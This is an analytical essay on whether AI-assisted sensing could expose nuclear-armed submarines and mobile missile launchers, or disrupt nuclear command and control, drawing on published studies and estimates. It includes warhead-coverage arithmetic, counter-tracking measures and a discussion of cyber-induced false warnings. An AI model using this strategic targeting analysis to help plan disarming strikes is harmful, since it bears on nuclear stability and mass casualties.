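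AI could extend detection range by picking out fainter sounds. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, it is about 350 times fainter at 19 times the distance. In shallow water, where the surface and seabed confine the sound, it might be only about 19 times fainter, ignoring absorption by the seabed. A classifier would have to work with this weaker signal without raising more false alarms. Stefanick writes that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and he doubts that improvements in processing will even keep up with quieter submarines.

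Doubling the range is easier to imagine and would cut the search from 187 days to 94, a large gain for a navy fighting a long war. But the chance of finding all five submarines in ten days would still be only about 0.15%.

AI could also save the time that crews waste on false contacts. If a hunter met one after every ten hours of searching and spent another ten hours investigating it, a perfect classifier would double its search rate. But Stefanick's case already assumes no false contacts, so this improvement would bring a real search closer to his figures without contributing to the factor of 19.

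AI could also shrink the area to be searched. Software might combine satellite images of ports, contacts from seabed arrays and records of past patrols to predict where a submarine is likely to be. For a ten-day search, it would have to narrow each submarine's location to an area about the size of Belgium, and keep doing so as the submarine moved. China has only six missile submarines, so the software would have few patrols to learn from, and commanders can vary their routes.

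Because these gains would multiply, doubling the detection range, doubling the number of hunters and cutting the search area to a fifth would together make the search 20 times as fast, without any single spectacular advance. This is the strongest argument for taking narrow AI seriously here, and it resembles Winter-Levy's scenario of software that merges data from many existing sensors. But all three improvements would have to work at once, against a navy trying to defeat them. Using 20 attack submarines would also take up two-fifths of the American fleet.

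### How the US Navy trailed Soviet submarines

A navy can avoid having to search for submarines by waiting outside a port and following each one as it leaves. According to an account republished by Strategic Study India (2015), this was the American plan from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. The US Navy made its own submarines quieter and laid a network of hydrophones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), off the American coast and at narrow passages between the Soviet Union and the open ocean. Its attack submarines would then trail Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments, ready to sink them.

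Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He was confident that the United States could seriously damage the Soviet missile submarine force at very short notice. An officer's recollection of his own side's success does not prove that the navy followed every boat all the time, but it is much stronger evidence than any simulation because it describes real submarines at sea. It also shows that one side can expose the other's fleet while its own stays hidden.

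Soviet leaders knew part of this. In the 1970s the CIA concluded that the Soviet Navy knew of American proposals to trail its missile submarines and expected to meet Western submarines on the way to the open sea. But the Soviet Union learned how noisy its submarines were from a spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, and the American lead began to shrink only in the mid-1970s. A fleet can evidently be vulnerable for years before its owner understands how vulnerable it is. The Soviet Union then acquired quieting technology and began keeping its missile submarines in bastions, which are defended seas close to home.

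Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a lead over Russia or China. A pursuer trailing a submarine by sound alone generally has to be able to move faster than its target without being heard. The United States also has only 50 attack submarines, down from the 96 it had in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. Trailing every Russian and Chinese missile submarine from port would tie up many of those 50 when the United States would also want them to protect aircraft carriers and sink an invasion fleet off Taiwan.

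Of the three countries' submarines, China's are probably the easiest to hear, though the evidence is old and conflicting. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence rated China's Jin-class missile submarine as easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Chinese sources have compared its noise with that of America's Los Angeles class. James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese boats were too quiet for the navy to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began, and he urged it to follow every patrol from the start. If AI improves passive sonar, China has more to fear from it than the United States does, although most Chinese warheads are on land.

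### Disagreement about ocean transparency

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustic sensors, lidar and AI. Sanchez concludes that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that its gains would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

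In the summary of an earlier talk on the same study, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained why he rejected the other technologies. He argued that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the limits that submarine hunters face, and that satellites and lidar would need technical advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. He based these judgements on order-of-magnitude estimates, which are enough to rule out a method that falls short by a factor of a thousand. His view of AI depends more on results in the unclassified literature, and a navy with a much better sonar classifier would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

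Stefanick's view of AI is similar. The most successful neural networks he found were used alongside models of ocean physics and conventional signal processing. He also expects AI to help the defender more than the hunter. Fixed sensors near home can record the local background continuously, and the defender can label the recordings correctly because it knows where its own ships are. A hunter thousands of kilometres from home has neither advantage. Pentagon reviewers cleared Stefanick's article before publication, so it could not have revealed a classified breakthrough.

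Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They estimated an 80% chance that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s, and warned that hiding submarines might then be impossible. The estimate was 88% if methods of avoiding detection did not improve, and 71% for a state without the West's geographical advantages.

The researchers, most of them from the Australian National University, based these figures on expert judgements. At a workshop in 2019 they identified ten developments that might matter, such as better batteries, underwater communications and ocean models, and gave each an even chance of succeeding. They then judged how strongly progress in one field would drive progress in another, and added opinions from 16 publications. They combined everything into a probability using Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts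 use to handle uncertain evidence.

The 80% figure reflects the researchers' own inputs. Only three developments directly affect the final estimate. The researchers judged that either successful integration of sensor systems or better knowledge of ocean geography would make transparency 90% likely, and that success in avoiding detection would make continued concealment 75% likely. A single think-tank report by Bryan Clark supplied evidence on eight of the ten developments, so many of the opinions were not independent. The researchers relied on a paper about finding sharks through traces of DNA in seawater to judge that new sensors were 90% likely to be able to detect the next generation of quiet submarines.

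Their definition of transparency is also weaker than a disarming strike requires. They call an ocean transparent if sensors can cover it finely enough to detect large objects such as submarines. Their model has no terms for false alarms, search time or the difficulty of holding tracks on a whole fleet. They have a reasonable point about the distant future, since nobody in 2020 could list the sensors of the 2050s, and an assessment of today's technologies may miss the one that matters. But this justifies uncertainty rather than confidence in the 80% figure. Norman Friedman, writing for the same university project a year earlier, had concluded that missile submarines were likely to become less vulnerable.

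David Stupples expects change sooner, in an essay published by his university, City St George's in London. He thinks AI will let navies predict where submarines will go instead of only reacting to contacts. By the 2030s, he writes, the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies are to radar. Asia Times gives his date as the mid-2030s.

The comparison with radar overlooks that radar gave defenders a new physical signal, a strong echo from an aircraft many kilometres away, whereas AI mostly makes better use of signals that existing sensors already collect. Prediction might well shorten a search by showing hunters where to look first, but Stupples would need evidence of how much it shrinks the search area before anyone could estimate when the oceans will become transparent. He also notes that naval officers will have to understand why an AI system recommends an action before they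 trust it, and they would need far more trust to fire at a fleet than to investigate a contact.

### Satellites, lasers, magnetic sensors and drones

Some claims about transparency rely on signals other than sound. A submarine leaves a turbulent wake that can reach the surface and slightly change how the water there reflects radar. American and Soviet scientists began studying this effect in the 1970s. Satellite radar would be attractive for watching large areas because it works at night and through cloud.

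Chinese researchers cited by Stefanick found in simulations that radar could reveal a submarine's wake under the right conditions. Detection became much less likely when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. A missile submarine on patrol is usually both slow and deep. Stefanick found no evidence that any satellite could reliably search for and track one in the open ocean.

Lidar works like radar but uses pulses of laser light, which can travel some distance into the water. Under its Guanlan project, China plans to use lidar from orbit to study the upper ocean, and Bradbury and colleagues cite a news report that Chinese scientists hope to locate submarines as deep as 500 metres. Stefanick starts from a published computer model in which a satellite needs about one joule per pulse to get a usable reflection. A satellite in low orbit moves some 7,000 metres a second, so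 it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times. That requires a laser of about two kilowatts, which is attainable, since laser weapons start at around ten kilowatts. Clouds are a harder problem, covering between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait depending on the season. Any other object of similar size would also look like a submarine. AI might help sort some of these objects, but it could not overcome the cloud cover.

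A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Current sensors can detect this distortion at about one kilometre, and some researchers claim that quantum sensors could detect it at six. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sixfold increase in range requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive, which must also distinguish the distortion from natural magnetic noise.

The range would matter because aircraft can carry these sensors. An aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour with a sensor range of six kilometres on each side would sweep 24 times as much sea per hour as one of Stefanick's attack submarines. It would therefore search fast enough, if it could survive over defended waters and tell submarines from wrecks and geological features.

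The public evidence does not yet support a six-kilometre range. 19FortyFive relays a report that a Chinese team, led by Wang Xuefeng at a state aerospace company, designed a quantum sensor for the South China Sea. It removes blind zones that affect older sensors near the equator, but it is only as sensitive as a device NATO countries already use. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concludes that quantum sensors may improve detection but probably not enough to destabilise deterrence. Separating a submarine's magnetic signal from background noise remains difficult, and AI could help with that step.

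Underwater drones could bring short-range sensors close to their targets. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* (Baker, 2024) argues that these drones are already transforming what navies can detect, and that American policymakers must plan for a time when sensors are everywhere and the missile submarine fleet is vulnerable. Cheap drones with good navigation software would overcome the shortage of attack submarines.

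Stefanick objects that drones' limited energy and communication range would make trailing submarines require a very large fleet. According to a Chinese study he cites, a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at about 9 kilometres an hour, but only 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour. No drone could follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol, so another would have to be close enough to take over wherever the submarine went. If drones can signal one another over 10 kilometres, they would have to wait at 10-kilometre intervals. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, with many more in transit or under repair.

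This number depends mainly on how far the drones can signal. If they could signal across 50 kilometres, the same grid would need only 4,000 drones, which a rich state might be able to afford. But sending a signal that far through water takes a loud source, which the submarine's crew would hear. Better AI could reduce the need to communicate if each drone could predict where the submarine was going, but it would not give the drones more energy. A smaller fleet is more plausible at a narrow strait or outside a port, where the hunters know roughly where a submarine must pass. However, the defender can patrol those places too.

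### China's undersea sensors

China's undersea surveillance programme is the largest publicly known test of these ideas. China completed a shore-based fibre-optic listening system in 2010, and in 2017 state media announced plans to spend more than 2 billion renminbi, about $300 million, on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer describe the wider programme in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* as five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, that make it harder for American and allied submarines to hide.

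During Joint Sea-2025, an exercise near Vladivostok, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracks and ocean data in real time. Graham and Singer regard the exercise as an early demonstration of an automated system for finding and attacking submarines. It is evidence that the two navies can exchange data, which any sensor network would need to do, but not that they can find a quiet submarine whose crew is trying to avoid them.

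The most dramatic claim, from Chinese articles that Asia Times says may have had state approval, is that the network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, responded that this would require several connected layers of active and passive sensors. China would presumably also need a lot of data on the sounds and other signatures of its targets. Getting that data may be the hardest part of building an AI system to find them, because American missile submarines are among the quietest in the world and China has had few chances to record them.

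Even if the 5% figure were correct, it would not mean that China could disarm the United States, because it could apply only to submarines within reach of the sensors. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and do not need to approach the Chinese coast. Stefanick estimates that searching those waters would take about ten times as long as searching a Russian or Chinese patrol area. Extending the sensor network across the American patrol areas would require a huge construction effort, which the United States could notice before it was complete.

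Near China, the submarines at risk are mostly American attack submarines. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Horowitz (2026) warned that greater Chinese undersea capacity would make it much harder to deter Beijing over Taiwan, because no other force matches the stealth and striking power of these submarines. He cautioned that public information about the Chinese programme is limited and that his conclusions are tentative.

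The same sensors protect China's missile submarines by exposing any American submarine that tries to trail them. Russia is building a similar system, called Harmony, in the Arctic. Both countries can train classifiers on the steady flow of recordings from their home waters, so countries with vulnerable fleets may be the first to benefit greatly from AI in submarine detection. If Washington decided it could not tolerate China's network, the danger to American attack submarines in a war over Taiwan would be a stronger reason than any threat to American nuclear retaliation.

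## How AI could help track mobile missiles

A missile truck is in some ways easier to find than a submarine. Light and radar waves travel well through air, so a satellite can photograph a launcher directly. Finding China's missile trucks would also matter more to China than finding its submarines, because it relies far more on truck-borne missiles.

Forecasts of satellite tracking differ widely. Townsend (2021), in *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, wrote that satellites would soon observe military forces anywhere, at any time and in any conditions, in nearly real time. MacDonald (2021), in *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to make mobile missiles much more vulnerable.

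### How launchers hide

In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li Bin (2007) of Tsinghua University worked out the size of China's DF-31 launcher from photographs on the internet. Li reports that it is about 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and weighs 56 tonnes with its missile. These figures are close to the upper limits in Chinese road regulations, so the launcher can use ordinary roads. Li suspects that China accepted a smaller warhead and a shorter range to make this possible.

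Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, present a less favourable picture for the side hiding its missiles. They estimate that the later DF-31A and its launcher weigh about as much as the Soviet SS-25, which weighed more than 100 tons. A vehicle this heavy can use only certain roads, so a searcher can rule out the rest. It also travels with other vehicles. A Soviet launcher was accompanied by a mobile command centre, a supply vehicle with a field kitchen, a large fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle. A convoy is easier to recognise than a single truck, and its crews may talk to one another by radio.

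Launchers spend most of their time standing still under cover. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that crews can choose to move in short bursts when tracking is difficult, such as at night or under heavy cloud. If launchers move only when no sensor is overhead, whoever is tracking them becomes less and less certain of where they are, according to a research plan in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*.

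### Sensors that could find a launcher

Optical and infrared cameras on satellites can show objects less than a metre across, enough to distinguish one type of truck from another. Clouds block both kinds of camera, and optical cameras also need daylight.

Radar avoids both problems. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected at many points along a satellite's path into a sharp image, which works well for parked vehicles. To find moving vehicles, the radar can instead look for the slight change in frequency that motion causes in an echo. This mode filters out stationary objects and detects vehicles that are moving towards or away from the satellite fast enough.

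Drones can stay over one area and film continuously. In the 1980s the United States began developing a stealthy high-altitude drone to follow Soviet launchers, but the Cold War ended before it could enter service. Long and Green regard the RQ-170, a stealth drone whose existence became public in 2009, as its descendant. RQ-170s flew undetected over Iran and Pakistan, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. Long and Green suggested the drone might reach western and central China from Afghanistan, a route that became much harder when American forces left Afghanistan in 2021.

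Small ground sensors can pick up the sound, vibration, heat or magnetic field of a passing truck. The United States dropped early versions along the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War. Later versions are small enough to pass for rocks, and they transmit to satellites in short bursts that are hard to detect. Agents might also hide a tracking device on a launcher if they could get near it.

Intercepted radio signals can reveal a launcher's location in two ways. If several receivers pick up the same transmission, analysts can work out where it came from, although satellites alone narrow this down only to an area several kilometres across. If analysts can decrypt the message, they may learn the launcher's exact position, for example when a crew reports reaching a numbered site whose location the analysts know.

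### What AI adds

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that finding launchers was in many ways a proven application of AI, because it involves recognising patterns in large amounts of data. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can take photographs that developers could use to train a classifier. But he gave no example of software finding a hidden launcher in wartime, and a launcher on parade looks very different from one under netting in a forest.

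As with sonar, even an excellent classifier will raise many false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are among a million other vehicles, and the software recognises 99 of the launchers but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other vehicles. It will produce about 1,000 false targets, so only 99 of its 1,099 alerts, or 9%, will be right. An attacker that fired two warheads at each flagged vehicle would need about 2,200, more than the United States has deployed, and would still miss the launcher that the software failed to recognise.

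A second sensor could remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm 98 launchers and only one other vehicle. Software that sends a drone or a second satellite to check each alert may therefore help more than a better classifier. But the two sensors will make some of the same errors. If the defender has deployed 100 decoys that fool both, about half the confirmed targets will be decoys.

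AI could also learn where launchers usually go. Over months or years, it might link particular garrisons to the roads, refuelling points and launch sites their launchers use, and then detect when a fuel tanker's movements suggest that a launcher is nearby. Long and Green stress that an intelligence service has to build up such knowledge over time. AI would have little to learn from if the defender kept its launchers in garrison until a crisis, and the old patterns would be misleading if the defender changed its habits during one.

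### Delay between sighting and impact

A sighting goes out of date as soon as the launcher drives on. If a launcher can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after a time *t* it could be anywhere in an area of

*A* = π(*vt*)²

Ten minutes after it was last seen, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After one minute the area is only about 3 square kilometres, so looking ten times as often shrinks it by a factor of 100.

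Most of this gain disappears if the attacker's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, because the launcher keeps moving during the flight. The table shows the worst case, in which the attacker fires just before the next look. It uses Li's figures for the average density of Chinese roads when he wrote and for a 100-kiloton American warhead, which can destroy a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres away.

| Time between looks | Time from last look to impact | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads to cover the area | Warheads to cover only its roads |
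|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1,257 km² | 76 | 37 |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 380 km² | 23 | 11 |
| None (continuous view) | 10 minutes | 314 km² | 19 | 9 |

Even an attacker that watched the launcher continuously until firing would need about nine warheads to be sure of hitting it. Winter-Levy suggested that AI could shrink the area to be attacked by orders of magnitude, though more frequent observation alone would not achieve this.

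AI might help track a mobile missile by predicting where its launcher will go. Suppose the software knows which road the launcher is on and which way it is going, and can predict its average speed to within 10%. After 11 minutes, the launcher would be somewhere on a stretch of road about 2.2 kilometres long, which one warhead would cover. Around 2000, Pentagon planners envisaged a simple version of this for a radar constellation. The software would have assumed that a vehicle kept its speed and stayed on the road, and at a junction it would have followed every branch. Machine learning could estimate which branch the driver was likely to take. But a driver could defeat the prediction by stopping under a bridge for five minutes.

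The attacker could also shorten the delay by striking from a drone or aircraft already overhead, or by correcting its missile's aim in flight. But aircraft would have to survive over the defender's territory, and they could not approach every launcher in China at once without alerting its leaders.

### The American effort against Soviet launchers

Long and Green make the best-documented case that mobile missiles are easier to find than most experts believe. The Soviet Union deployed the truck-borne SS-25 in 1985, and that July the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles vulnerable. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon set up a well-funded Mobile Missile Task Force.

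Intercepted signals seem to have been the United States' most productive source for tracking Soviet mobile missiles. Long and Green cite a Russian officer who, relying on Western press reports, wrote that in the 1980s the United States had located Soviet missile trains from their coded radio exchanges with command centres. Long and Green think the same methods would probably have worked against missile trucks.

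The Air Force also tried to shorten the delay between finding a launcher and firing at it. A 1988 study concluded that new procedures could retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. Planners expected to use several warheads against any launcher they had located only roughly. They may also have meant to send B-2 stealth bombers to search for launchers, though there were real doubts that the bombers could get through Soviet air defences.

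How well any of this worked is still secret. The NSA history has two pages on the agency's contribution, and censors blacked out both. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but predicted that critics would object to how often they relied on words such as "likely" and "could have". The documents firmly establish that the United States spent heavily on the problem and thought it could be solved, but not how many launchers it could have hit on a given day.

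The goal was also much more modest than a disarming strike. If the Soviet Union had sent out 100 launchers, an American force that met the upper figure of 75% would have left 25.

### The hunts for Iraqi and Iranian launchers

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used truck-mounted launchers to fire Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition controlled the air and flew about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers, but it had no confirmed kills of mobile ones. Sceptics often cite this failure as evidence that mobile missiles are safe.

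Long and Green call it a poor analogy:

- The United States had not studied the Scud force beforehand, and did not know its launch sites and hiding places when the war began.
- Iraqi commanders used landlines and couriers, which gave American listeners little to intercept.
- The hunters had conventional bombs on fairly slow aircraft, so they needed exact locations. A nuclear missile arrives faster and destroys a much wider area.
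- A Scud and its launcher weigh less than half as much as an SS-25, which makes them harder to spot and easier to move.
- Scuds threatened allies with inaccurate conventional warheads, so American pilots did not take great risks to find them.

These are good reasons to expect a nuclear power to do better against launchers it has watched for years. The point about communications is weaker against China. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear force could rely on landlines and couriers, because its orders would arrive slowly and enemy strikes might cut the lines. But China's forces have practised retaliating slowly. In an exercise that Li describes from Chinese press reports, launchers went on patrol after a mock nuclear attack, and their crews fitted warheads on the fifth day and simulated a launch on the eighth. A force that can wait a week can also keep its radios off, though waiting would give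 the attacker a week to search for it.

In its 2006 war against Hezbollah, Israel's air force destroyed most of the group's longest-range rockets on the first day, but many small ones survived. In June 2025 Israel hunted Iranian missile launchers in a war it had begun to set back Iran's nuclear programme. Israeli aircraft operated over much of the country, yet Iran was still firing missiles on the twelfth and last day. Control of the air let Israel attack launchers wherever it found them, an advantage that no country could expect over Russia or China at the start of a war. Iran's continued fire means that the hunt was incomplete even with this advantage, but it does not show how much AI helped Israel find the launchers it did locate.

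### Could China's launchers survive?

Li asked what would happen if the United States knew where every Chinese launcher was at the moment the American missiles were fired. He assumed that missiles from American submarines would take 14 minutes to arrive and that the launchers would keep driving the whole time. The number of warheads needed to destroy each launcher depended on its speed and on how many roads it could choose from.

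| Speed of launcher | Warheads needed, average road density | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

The two lower speeds are the limits for hilly and flat country on the simplest class of standard Chinese road. Li assumed that China would have about 20 launchers, so even with 80 warheads aimed at each launcher, the United States could have covered them all with the 1,632 warheads of one type on its submarines. He concluded that moving would not save China's missiles if the United States could find them, and that they needed to stay hidden.

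The balance has shifted in China's favour since Li's estimate. China has 132 mobile ICBM launchers, and covering all of them would take about 1,060 to 2,110 warheads if they drove at 40 kilometres an hour. The United States had about 2,000 warheads on its submarines when Li wrote and has about 970 today, out of some 1,770 deployed in all. It would also need warheads for China's 343 silos. In hilly country, where launchers have to drive slowly, covering the mobile force would take only about 260 to 530 warheads, which the United States could still supply. These figures leave out the nuclear-capable DF-26 launchers. American forces could load more warheads from storage, though an opponent might notice.

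In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how much of China's force would have survived an attack by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 or 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu attributes this to a Chinese belief that deterrence needs very little and that political control of the weapons matters more than their survival. In an earlier talk on the model, Wu (2019) judged it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength.

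If Wu is right, Chinese leaders lived for decades with a vulnerability that American planners would have considered intolerable, and they did not attack the sensors that caused it. This is some evidence against the idea that better tracking would quickly provoke China to attack. But China has built far more missiles since 2010, which suggests that its leaders want less risk now.

Li expected a different response. If Beijing came to believe American claims that launchers could be tracked all the time, it might keep nuclear warheads on its missiles as they moved around the country. That would increase the danger of accidents and theft in peacetime. He also feared that the claims might mislead American leaders into taking risks over Taiwan.

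### Constellations of radar satellites

The United States has been trying to track vehicles from orbit since the 1990s. The Discoverer II programme, started in 1998, was meant to lead to 24 radar satellites at about $100 million each. Congress ended it in 2000 over doubts about cost and schedule. A successor was due to have its first operational satellite in 2015 but never launched one. The US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, have since revived the idea of tracking moving ground targets from space.

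Li tested a 21-satellite design for the successor. Each satellite could see a given place for about 13 minutes before the next one took over. He found several gaps that a launcher's crew could exploit.

A radar low on the horizon cannot see over obstacles beside the road. It would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher on a street lined with three-storey buildings, slightly better than a one-in-four chance on a road between hills, and almost no chance on a road under trees.

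The radar also loses a vehicle that is moving across its line of sight, because the distance between them hardly changes. At 20 kilometres an hour, a launcher disappears when its direction is within about 7 degrees of perpendicular to the beam. If it drives straight on, it stays invisible for 36 to 100 seconds and covers 200 to 560 metres. If it turns at a busy junction, it may reappear among other trucks, and the radar cannot distinguish it from them. AI could help identify it by comparing the vehicles' sizes, speeds and likely routes. At 60 kilometres an hour, a launcher would disappear only within about 2 degrees of perpendicular, so driving faster makes it easier to track, although it also makes it harder to hit.

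Finally, crews could cover the truck with a box whose flat sides reflect radar away from the satellite. If the box cut the echo to a fifth of its original strength, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21. It would need 200 if the echo fell to a fiftieth, and more than 2,100 at the theoretical limit of a thousandth.

MacDonald simulated whole satellite constellations and attacks on both a major and a lesser nuclear power. He found tracking would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, or several billion per satellite. If AI makes military engineering as cheap as Pimpale expects, the price could fall to tens of billions, which a superpower could afford. The countermeasures available to launcher crews therefore protect launchers better than the cost of tracking does.

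### Tunnels, decoys, jamming and attacks on satellites

MacDonald judged that many countermeasures to radar tracking were cheap or already available. Lalwani gave the example of hanging netting over roads. Netting that blocks or scatters radar waves would hide a launcher however good the software was, because the sensor would collect no useful data for it to analyze. Long stretches of covered road would also let a launcher enter at one end and leave by any of several exits.

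Tunnels make mobile missiles even harder to locate. Satellites can watch the entrances and software can count what goes in and out, but the attacker still has to work out which of several tunnels holds the missile. A launcher has to come out to fire, so a drone waiting near the entrance would have a good chance of catching it. Li cites Chinese press reports that launch preparation took about half an hour in an exercise around 2004, though crews today may be faster.

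A defender can use decoys to exploit an attacker's limited number of warheads. If China built three convincing decoys for each of its 132 launchers, an attacker would face 528 targets. At 8 warheads per target, it would need more than 4,200 warheads, which is more than the whole American stockpile. A convincing decoy has to move like a launcher, give off similar heat and travel with a similar convoy, and AI that compares data from several types of sensor would expose cheap decoys. The defender can also mislead the software through what it lets the attacker see. If a country always displayed its launchers in one configuration and hid them in another, its rival would train its classifier on the wrong configuration.

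Jamming favours the defender because a radar pulse weakens on the way down and its echo weakens again on the way back, while a jammer's signal makes the trip only once. A fairly weak transmitter on the ground can therefore drown out the echo of a truck. But the hunter can infer from jamming that someone in the area has something to hide, so the defender would have to jam many empty places as well.

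In a crisis, a state could shoot down or disable satellites to open gaps in coverage, though Lalwani considered this too provocative to be likely in peacetime. If one of Li's 21 satellites were lost, a place would go unwatched for about 13 minutes whenever that satellite was due overhead. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could drive almost 9 kilometres in that time. With a constellation of several hundred satellites, others would still be in view, and the state would need to destroy many of them to open a gap. Large numbers of cheap satellites may therefore weaken this countermeasure more than any advance in AI does.

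Hunters will respond to each of these measures. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) argues that cyber technologies are already radically improving the search, and predicts that the contest between hunter and hunted will be the central arms race for decades. The institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes hiding and hunting as two systems that evolve together. Pimpale thinks that satellites and AI could find most dispersed launchers, and that a country with better AI would adapt faster than its opponent. He concedes that a defender can add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Netting also takes far less time to put up than a satellite, however good the hunter's software is.

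The United States also has a reason to get better at hiding mobile missiles. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, questions whether the conventional missile launchers of new US Army and Marine units could survive Chinese surveillance. Methods that protect these launchers would also protect Chinese and Russian nuclear launchers.

### Are launchers closer to exposure than submarines?

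Public evidence suggests that mobile missile launchers are easier to find than submarines. Existing satellites can already photograph a launcher in the open, whereas no public evidence shows that any satellite can reliably find a submarine on patrol. Roads limit where a launcher can go, and its convoy and radio traffic give software more data to analyze. AI would be improving a search that already succeeds some of the time.

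A mobile launcher's advantage over a submarine is speed. At 60 kilometres an hour, with roads in every direction, a launcher could leave hunters with as large an area to search after about an hour and a half as a slow submarine could after twelve hours. Hunters therefore need to observe launchers far more often, and in a country as large as China they can do so only from space or with drones that get past its air defences.

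A Chinese submarine that escapes carries 12 warheads, while China's truck-borne missiles average little more than one per launcher. Better tracking would therefore reduce a mobile missile force gradually. If the United States could destroy 75% of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers, the upper end of its 1985 goal against the Soviet Union, 33 would survive. Even with one warhead each, they could fire about three times as many warheads as American missile defences could cover.

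## How AI could threaten nuclear command and control

An attacker who disabled a rival's command networks might not have to find every launcher and submarine. Arceneaux argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that weaknesses in these networks undermine the common view that a secure second strike is easy to obtain.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI might help an attacker track command vehicles and aircraft, or target early-warning satellites. He thought cyber operations were the most plausible way for AI to threaten command and control, but also the most uncertain.

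### Warning, decision and orders

*On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) lists five functions of the American nuclear command and control system: detecting and assessing an attack, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, receiving and carrying out the president's orders, and managing the forces. If warning fails, leaders may not learn of an attack until it lands. If the links between leaders fail, they may be unable to confer or to trust what they see. If the transmission of orders fails, crews with working missiles will not receive their instructions.

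Lalwani put the number of separate American systems at more than 150, including infrared satellites, radars, command centres and communication links. Shanahan (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that even the fullest official descriptions omit many conventional networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear ones.

Nuclear command and control must ensure that weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire otherwise, which Hays calls the always/never rule. These demands conflict. Requiring crews to have a confirmed order before they act prevents accidents, but it also means that a broken communications link can stop a working weapon from being fired.

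American officials have worried about such failures for decades. In 1979 a US Air Force group called the warning and communications systems "fragile", according to a declassified history cited in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016). Two years later a Pentagon report found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive an attack and stay in contact with their forces. The networks have improved since, but the public summary of a 2015 audit still acknowledged gaps.

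Accidents have exposed other weaknesses. NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, has received false reports of missile launches from faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape that someone loaded into a live system by mistake. Gartzke and Lindsay reason that an attacker could, at least technically, cause such errors deliberately. They also point out that NORAD noticed and corrected the errors, and that an attacker would find it very hard to gather the necessary intelligence, plan the operation and conceal it.

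### How long the silence would have to last

A cyberattack would probably delay retaliation rather than prevent it for good. Winter-Levy suggests that a delay might give an attacker time to track submarines and launchers. Pimpale expects cyberattacks to slow leaders' response while incoming missiles destroy the silos. How much a delay helps the attacker depends on the weapon.

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a warning system that failed for that long could leave the victim's silo-based missiles in the ground when the warheads arrived.

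An hour of silence would give submarine hunters almost no advantage. At the search rate in Stefanick's case, it would raise their chance of finding a particular missile submarine by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and a full day would raise it by about 1.6 points.

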